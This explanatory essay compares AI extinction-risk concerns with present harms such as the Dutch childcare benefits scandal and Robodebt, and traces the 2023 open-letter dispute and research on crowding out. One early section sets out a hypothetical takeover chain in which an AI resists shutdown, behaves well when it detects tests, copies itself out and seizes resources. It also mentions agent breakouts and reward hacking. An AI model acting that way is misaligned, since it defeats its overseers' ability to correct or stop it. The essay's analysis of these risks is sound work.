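# Extinction Risk and Present Harms: How Competing AI Concerns Shape Public Debate and International Talks

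## What separates fear of AI extinction from concern about present harms?

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some worry most about extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all people. Others worry most about present harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people), surveillance and unsafe chatbots. Many people worry about both, and the dispute is mostly over priority. It matters outside the field because newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money and diplomats have limited time, and each side says the other is taking these resources away from its own concerns.

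### A benefits scandal and an extinction scenario

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using software to estimate how likely each childcare benefit application was to contain errors. Applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). When the software selected a family, officials suspended the family's benefits and opened an investigation. The civil servant on the case could not see what had produced the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Parents had to repay large sums at once over something as small as a missing signature. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

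It is less clear how much of this the software caused. Amnesty International treats the model as a small but important part of a scandal that also involved harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored warnings. The number of victims is not settled either. Of 69,000 people who applied for redress, the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's official statement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a later report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. If all of them are among the 43,000, some 23,000 victims remain. The discrimination is better established. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75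 million and called its handling of applicants' dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

No such file exists for extinction. The case for taking it seriously starts from a chain of events that could happen, and a common version runs like this:

1. A company trains an AI system to carry out long projects on its own, and training leaves the system with a goal slightly different from the one its developers meant.
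2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so the system gathers resources and resists shutdown.
3. Developers would correct a system that did this openly, so it behaves well whenever it detects a test.
4. It copies itself to computers outside the company and persuades people to do what it cannot do itself.
5. By the time its operators notice, they can no longer stop it. It takes over the land, energy and industry that people need to live, or kills people because they might interfere.

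The first four steps draw on abilities and tendencies that Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) checked against 19 experimental studies of systems released up to mid-2025, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for its quality and direction, not a probability. The evidence was broadest for deception. Two studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence leaned slightly against systems understanding their own situation, which step three requires. The experiments did not measure the fifth step, which does not follow automatically from the other four. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists other possible outcomes, including a permanent dystopia and the complete marginalisation of humanity.

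The field has several related terms because of those other endings. "Existential risk" usually covers extinction and permanent collapse or disempowerment. "Extreme risk" covers extinction and lesser catastrophes, such as an attack that kills thousands. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, though since 2026 the Trump administration has also used the word for AI in general.

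Loss of control can be active, as in the scenario above, or passive, where people hand over decisions until nobody can follow or check them. The passive kind is closer to the Dutch case than the two stories suggest, because Dutch officials acted on a score whose reasons they could not inspect. But they could still switch the system off, which the victims of a full loss of control could not do.

### Four questions inside one distinction

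People often call the benefits scandal actual and the takeover hypothetical. Those labels conflate four questions: whether the harm has happened, how sure anyone can be that it will happen or happen again, how bad it would be, and which systems cause it.

An older pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", has the same problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used the two terms for when a problem arises, how advanced the AI behind it is, how well anyone understands it and how large it is. Some writers switched between these meanings in a single definition. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the labels name two clusters of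 issues, each with features that often occur together, rather than two ends of one scale. They sorted these features into capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. These match the four questions closely but not perfectly, since "impacts" covers how far into the future the effects reach, which is broader than whether the harm has happened.

People who treat a cluster of differences as a single scale end up answering claims that nobody made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two researchers who shared Bostrom's worry, pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether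 work on the problem now is important and likely to achieve anything.

Which law would help depends on which systems cause the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, demanded money back from welfare recipients and relied heavily on "income averaging", as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) describes. A computer spread a person's income evenly over a period and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000, more than ten times the number recognised in the Netherlands. Because the calculation was simple division, a rule for frontier models would not have covered it, and some people would hesitate to call this an AI harm at all.

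Old or simple systems can also have lasting effects. In March 2026, thirteen years after the Dutch model came into use, about 9,000 parents were still waiting for a damages commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them, according to Rijksoverheid. The government therefore asked them to choose a faster route. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that research organised around two clusters would neglect this combination of present technology and long-term consequences.

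One suggestion is that the main tension between the two communities is between certainty and high stakes. Someone who wants to work on a well-understood problem will tend to choose current systems, while someone who wants the highest stakes has to accept speculation. Values also matter. A person who believes that the worst-off have first claim on help may choose to work on discrimination however likely an AI takeover is. So may a person who thinks, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng once did, that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody can do anything productive about it yet. Someone could agree with Ng about this and still think extinction would be the worse outcome.

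The two sides also disagree about what should count as evidence. A benefits scandal can be documented with letters, bank statements and court files, but there would be no such record of loss of control until it happened, and no responsible researcher would let a dangerous system escape to learn whether it can. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against holding every risk to one standard of proof. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that formal estimates of catastrophic risk favour short chains of cause and effect and may miss slow ones, such as rights violations that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat. Both complaints seem fair, but explaining why evidence is scarce does not make either loss of control or this slow erosion more likely.

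### Five dangers compared

The four questions apply to five dangers that appear regularly in these debates. Much of the evidence comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of the first government summit on AI safety. They found that the use of AI to make non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, though its frequency is poorly measured. They also found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. They noted that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, count biased automated decisions about jobs and credit among the harms that softer language plays down.

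Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. According to a summary of the Bengio assessment by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, expert opinion on its likelihood ranges from implausible to likely enough to matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but that they already use limited forms of the relevant abilities in certain scenarios. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of the limits set for them have made its judgement of current capabilities more contentious.

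| Danger | Has it happened? | How sure is it to happen or continue? | How bad could it get? | Which systems cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Yes | Near certain to continue | Lost work and income across whole groups | Existing software, often built for one task |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Near certain to continue; numbers unknown | Grave for each victim | Existing image and video generators |
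| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes, on a limited scale | Near certain for ordinary attacks, uncertain for a catastrophic one | From theft to the failure of hospitals or power grids | Existing general-purpose models, with frontier models the most dangerous |
| AI-assisted bioweapon | No known attack | Disputed | Mass deaths | Frontier models, possibly including some already released |
| Loss of control | Not in the full sense | Disputed | Up to extinction | Probably systems more capable than today's |

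The entries are judgements, and the severity column gives a bad case for each danger, not a typical one. Even so, the line between "actual" and "hypothetical" falls in a different place in each column. If the test is whether the harm has happened, the line falls between cyberattacks and bioweapons. If the test is whether many people could die, cyberattacks belong with bioweapons and loss of control. If the test is whether the systems responsible already exist, bioweapons may well join the first three dangers, leaving only loss of control as hypothetical. A person can worry about bioweapons without believing in superintelligence, since the danger comes from someone using a capable AI assistant to do harm.

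The top and bottom rows differ on every question, which is probably why people still divide the debate into two camps. Anyone who compares hiring software with a machine takeover will see two separate subjects. The three rows in between don't fit this division, and they cover much of what legislatures and summits discuss.

### Words that take sides

After open letters about AI risk brought the dispute into the newspapers in 2023, people also argued about the terms used to describe it. Bristow and colleagues argue that "near term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle people who prioritize these problems by implying they are short-sighted. They say "long term" flatters the people who apply it to themselves, and may also be wrong if uncontrollable AI does serious damage within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction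 risk implies that biased policing software does not threaten the safety of the people it singles out. "Existential" is also ambiguous, since some writers apply it to threats against the existence of a particular community.

The word "hypothetical" can belittle extinction risk. Müller and Spielkamp define superintelligence as a hypothetical system, which is reasonable enough, since nobody has built one. They also say that they take long-term risks seriously. But elsewhere in the same paper they write of "imagined catastrophes", which shifts the meaning from "has not happened" towards "is not real". A nuclear war between great powers is hypothetical only in the sense that it has not happened, and governments spend heavily to prevent one.

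Bristow and colleagues identify many more groups than the two labels suggest, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries whose concerns neither stereotype covers. They trace much of the disagreement to differing views on how likely AI is to escape control, including disputes over how urgent the matter is, where money should go, and whether a critic is arguing in good faith.

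### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out means that attention or resources given to one danger cause another to get less than it otherwise would. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a newspaper runs 110 articles on AI risk in one year, 100 of them on present harms, and 250 the next year, 150 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has dropped from 91% to 60%, but the number has risen by half. Extinction talk crowded out present harms only if the paper would have run more than 150 articles on them without it. The paper might have run fewer if talk of extinction was what interested its editors in AI.

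Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims of this sort empirically, and at least three separate tests are possible.

The best evidence on whether fear of extinction displaces a person's concern about present harms comes from experiments. Researchers show a random half of the participants a warning about extinction and the other half something neutral, then ask everyone about discrimination or fraud. If those who saw the warning worry less about these harms, it displaced some of their concern. An ordinary survey is weaker evidence because answers may reflect how anxious people are in general, rather than how one worry affects another.

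To tell whether talk of extinction draws public attention and lawmaking away from present harms, researchers need records over time of media coverage, grants, bills, and how governments divide staff between, for example, a discrimination regulator and an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models; several have since changed their names). A fall in work on present harms just after a surge of extinction talk would suggest such an effect, but researchers would still have to exclude other causes, such as an election or a change of minister. Testimony from a funder or legislator who dropped one project in favour of another would be stronger evidence.

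International talks have tighter limits, since a two-day meeting has only so many sessions and a joint statement only so many paragraphs that every government will sign. These limits apply to the series of government AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Evidence that one concern displaced another there would come from agendas, successive drafts and negotiators' accounts. Even a clear omission may not show displacement, though. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in one year's edition of their report but dropped them from the 2026 edition. They said they wanted to complement other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. Whether those topics lost attention depends on what the panel does with them.

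A result at one of these levels is weak evidence about the others. Voters might keep worrying about fraud while their diplomats discuss only loss of control, or the reverse.

Attention to either danger could come at the expense of the other. The distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, has had more publicity. Bristow and colleagues describe the opposite complaint, that working only on present harms amounts to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". For example, a parliament that spends its session on deepfakes may never reach a bill on frontier models. Attention to one danger may also have no effect on attention to the other, or may help with both. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited budgets not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to take resources from better-evidenced risks to study it. They point out that some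 spending serves both purposes, such as tests of how well a model persuades people, which are useful against both an escaped AI and ordinary fraud.

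## How did two camps form around different AI dangers?

The two camps developed separately before most of their members began to disagree with each other. They trained in different subjects, published in different places and for years had little reason to read each other's work. Their disagreement became public in the spring of 2023, when researchers on both sides started writing open letters.

### Two lines of research

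Concern about extinction grew out of philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that people might get only one chance to give a machine far cleverer than themselves the right goals, because a machine with the wrong goals could prevent a second attempt. Work on the problem therefore had to begin before anyone knew how to build such a machine.

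Engineers needed something more definite to work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical programme to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues. They listed five problems:

- side effects, where a system damages something its designers forgot to mention
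- reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the task
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that takes too long to check
- safe exploration, or how a system can try new things without causing an accident
- distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training

None of these problems requires superintelligence. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody programmed it to avoid vases already has the first one. People who doubted Bostrom could therefore still join the field he had helped to start.

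Institutes, companies and celebrity followed. *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), an article in the magazine Current Affairs, complained that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had been remarkably successful at winning over audiences. They had spoken at the United Nations headquarters, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI to ensure that human-level AI "benefits all of humanity". Many supporters came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Some of its members are longtermists, who believe that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. They consider extinction worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

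Research on present harms started with systems that companies were already selling. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 1% of lighter-skinned men wrong. A single accuracy score for everyone would have hidden the difference. Three years later, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticized the race to build ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together based on how likely they are to occur together, without understanding them. The paper also warned that fluent text leads readers to imagine a mind behind it, a concern that later shaped the four researchers' response to talk of extinction.

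Researchers studying AI's present harms gathered around principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and gave particular weight to the experience of the people affected, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Their work became known as "AI ethics", while research on keeping advanced systems under control became known as "AI safety".

Roytburg and Miller say the two camps diagnose AI failures differently. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect that someone gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that it is reproducing an old injustice and ask who chose the objective. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a safety researcher might have asked whether the risk score measured what officials wanted it to, and an ethics researcher might have asked why officials were treating dual nationality as suspicious at all.

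### Early versions of the complaint

The distraction argument is much older than the letters of 2023. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made it in June 2016 in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that the hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She thought a superhuman predator might well look like the biggest risk to affluent white men, who faced few of the other threats. A year later, Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) replied that Crawford's points might be valid but did not address Bostrom's concern, and that critics who stressed how unlikely an intelligence explosion was had left out a central part of his case.

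By early 2023, the complaint that other problems should come before AI risk was common enough for Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) to give it a heading in *AI Risk Skepticism*, "Something Else Takes Priority". They replied that people didn't have to choose, since work on building safe machines would also help with many of the problems critics wanted to put first. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and they quoted a retort that it was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Their survey is a useful catalogue of objections but a poor test of them, because they set out to classify scepticism by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

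### The first international texts left extinction out

Governments took up rights and ethics first. In 2019 the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI that covered shared prosperity, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The safety principle comes closest to the extinction camp's concerns. It calls for AI systems that "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". A machine that threatened everyone would break that rule, and the 2023 pause letter quoted it in a footnote as a precedent. But the rule applies equally to a faulty braking system, and the principles do not mention extinction.

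UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI that nearly every country adopted. It deals with dignity, discrimination, privacy and the environment. UNESCO's members also agreed that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Their long-term worries were about how AI might affect people's sense of agency and worth. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the recommendation does not engage with long-term catastrophic risks and think it is also short on technical solutions.

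International texts before 2023 therefore dealt almost entirely with present harms, and people who worked on those harms risked losing some of that attention when extinction joined the agenda. People who feared extinction could reasonably say that governments had never discussed it.

### March to July 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark had co-founded, dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days later. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not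 cover systems already on the market.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the open letter calling for a pause on AI development by 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The total eventually passed 31,000. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some early names were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

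The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised a mix of concerns, though people often remember it as an extinction letter. It asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. It called for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. Its first footnote cited both Bostrom and "Stochastic Parrots".

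Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors did not welcome the citation of "Stochastic Parrots". They replied on 31 March in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru had founded. They agreed with the demand for watermarks, which they had also made in 2021, and with the view that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good recommendations. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" repeated the mistake they had warned about, because it treated software as an agent and drew blame away from the companies that built it. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, migrants at automated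 borders and the workers who filter disturbing output. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

This reply went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI. It listed the explosion of synthetic media as one of those harms, but the letter had proposed watermarks to deal with that, and the reply had just endorsed them. The criticism was more justified for the other two harms on the list, since the letter contained nothing on exploited workers or stolen data and very little on the power of a few companies.

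In May 2023, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly about AI. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years but had received much less attention.

A shorter text followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced a single sentence calling for the world to make preventing extinction by AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. The organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the preamble quoted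 in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In their own announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to make such concern more publicly acceptable.

The sentence contained no demand for a pause, a law or a budget, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign. The press release did call it "crucial" to address harms that people already felt. But Ryan Calo, a law professor who counted some signatories as friends, wrote in Undark that calling extinction a "priority" meant something else would have to wait, and that worry about extinction suited the industry.

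Late in June the editors of the journal *Nature* took the same side under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk fearmongering and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. They also said that governments planning consultations, including the forthcoming British summit, should invite researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities at risk. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, was impatient with "Doomster Twitter" but shared its view that the editors had dismissed existential risk without engaging with it.

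### Huw Price's answer to *Nature*

The fullest reply came from the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly, then the centre's director. In *Nature and the Machines*, published in July, Price and Connelly (2023) objected that the editors seemed to assume nobody could worry about two things at once. They also accused the journal of a basic error in handling risk, an argument that Price (2024) later made at greater length in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

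Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors test many people with chest pain whose hearts turn out to be healthy, because sending home one heart patient could be fatal. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is the worse mistake. Price thinks extinction warnings should be treated the way emergency doctors treat chest pain, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss them.

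Price used the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, to show how low the risk from AI should be. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Price suggested commercial aviation as a better standard for a danger to eight billion people. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, which he offered as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

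One objection to this argument is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price accepted the point in general but replied that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". As evidence, he cited a 2021 survey of people who already worked on long-term AI risk, who are more likely than most to think the risk is high.

Price argues convincingly that *Nature* was not entitled to dismiss the risk. The editors had no body of expert work showing that the danger was small enough to ignore. But a low bar for taking a danger seriously does not determine how much time or money it should get compared with discrimination or fraud. It also gives no reason to reject the editors' request to invite the people whom AI had already harmed.

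### Who pays, and where they publish

The best-documented donor in the 2023 dispute is Musk. According to PC Gamer, his foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the largest funder of the AI safety field. On the present-harms side, the Ford and MacArthur foundations helped launch the DAIR Institute.

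Both camps had ties to technology money, however. Crawford was at Microsoft when she complained about superintelligence, and Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google before she joined the AI company Hugging Face. The DAIR Institute reply itself described academics enjoying an "AI summer" as largely dependent on Silicon Valley for money. One large gift from Musk shows where one organisation got its funds, but it is little evidence of how the two camps' total funding compared.

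The two camps differ more clearly in where they publish. Ethics researchers have had two conferences of their own, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for their subject (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*), and they release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. Many work in company laboratories or small institutes. *Studying People to Study AI* cites critics who say that the safety field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism have made its members think alike and excluded outside voices.

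### How rarely they write together

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation through co-authorship. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

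Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people with the same label, compared with about half if two equal groups paired at random. The camps were also further apart than expected by chance. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety researchers and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the network's labels were shuffled at random.

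The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, yet 51% of the authors they analysed were mixed. Both figures seem possible only if the calculation excludes mixed authors or sorts them in some other way. A single paper with terms from both lists is enough for an author to count as mixed, so many of these authors may have no real involvement in the other camp.

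Roytburg and Miller's second finding, that contact between the camps depends on a handful of go-betweens, is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration seems to come from a few people who write with almost everyone, and they would have this effect whatever the two groups thought of each other. The study also left out preprints, and with them much of the safety side's output. Still, the small share of mixed papers does not depend on these disputed calculations, and it suggests that researchers seldom write about the two subjects together.

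Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about each other's field. They had a language model score 3,555 papers, about half from each side, and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field's positions. Of the rest, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 openly confronted the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely to be confrontational (1.48%, against 0.34% of safety papers). Safety papers tried to connect the fields more often (2.14% against 1.19%). These numbers are small, and when the two researchers first checked the model's scores by hand, their agreement was only moderate.

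Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the large group "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields. However, their scores cannot distinguish papers that avoid these tensions from papers to which they are irrelevant. Someone studying how a neural network stores facts, for example, has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The counts do show that the exchanges of 2023 were unusual. Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacked the other field, so anyone who knew the camps only from newspapers and open letters would have greatly overestimated how much time they spent fighting.

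AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want AI systems that people can understand, tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and better rules, but for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation of a system's output so that a rejected applicant can appeal, while a safety researcher may want one so that a developer can detect deceptive behavior in a model.

### People who fit neither camp

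Some people had rejected the choice well before 2023. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who wrote *Bridging the Gap* (2021), came from different parts of the field. Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas worked at Price's old centre in Cambridge. They thought the division was "fuzzy" and probably overstated, but feared that it could become real if enough people believed in it. Policymakers might begin to see researchers as rival interest groups rather than experts. They compared this with nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 had reduced an uncertain field to a caricature.

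They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their deeper disagreement. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. Someone worried about discriminatory AI and someone worried about deceptive AI, for example, could both support independent audits.

Others connected present harms with extinction risk. In 2022, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented a paper at the AIES ethics conference on current and near-term AI as a potential contributor to existential risk, which the Future of Life Institute later cited in its pause letter. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 *TIME* article by the safety researchers Brauner and Chan, argued that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop discussing present harms, and that work on current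 problems could help prevent the worst ones. That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, signed a joint letter calling for three American policies to address current and future harms together.

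## How could attention to one AI danger displace the other?

The distraction argument usually appears in opinion pieces and interviews, where nobody has to spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected several versions of it, including the *Nature* editorial of 2023, and rebuilt the reasoning as two premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, allows technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
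2. If talk of extinction has those four effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

The complaint holds if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so their conclusion is not neutral, but their reasoning is easy to check.

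### The premises tested

For each effect they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction attracted the money. They think ChatGPT's success explains both the money and the fear, and that more investment could pay for work on either extinction risk or present harms.

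Executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics and campaigners with no product to sell also signed the extinction statement. Executives also dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies used that position to play down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but companies do it whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

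They found little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning officials about safety risks. A company trying to publicise those risks would have little reason to do that. A company could still distract people by talking about hypothetical future systems while playing down the harm its own products cause.

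California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples are dated, since California adopted a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025. They also show only which measures on present harms were adopted, and nobody knows how many more there would have been if lawmakers had never heard of extinction risk.

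Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention to one danger does not always reduce attention to another. They allow that some distraction is possible, for example over training data. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to clean bias and abuse out of the data first, while someone worried about extinction may think this would do nothing to reduce that risk. Overall, they call the argument "largely unsupported".

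That seems right for the argument as they rebuilt it, but they made it easier to refute than it needed to be. Their first premise asserts four effects together, so it is false if any one of them doesn't occur. A critic of the focus on extinction needs only one of the effects, and could even give up all four and argue that extinction takes up attention that present harms would otherwise have had.

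### Space in the news

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu describes limits on news space and public attention that support this simpler complaint. A typical American network newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times for about eight. Zhu doubted that more channels would help much, because viewers would not have more attention to give. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

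He put the competition into an equation. Suppose the two issues are fraud and extinction. The change from one week to the next in the share of people who worry most about fraud is then:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

M is the previous week's coverage of fraud, and Q is the share of people who were most worried about extinction. M × Q represents the people who switch to worrying most about fraud because of fraud stories. N is the coverage of extinction, and P is the share who were most worried about fraud, so N × P represents the people who switch the other way because of extinction stories. The data determine b and c, the strength of each effect.

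Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polls from 1990 and 1991, using the budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. War news reduced public concern about the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and deficit news reduced concern about the war during that October's government shutdown. But news about either the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, apparently because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships he measured fitted it. This is generous, since only two of those four were statistically significant and the other two relationships clearly showed the opposite.

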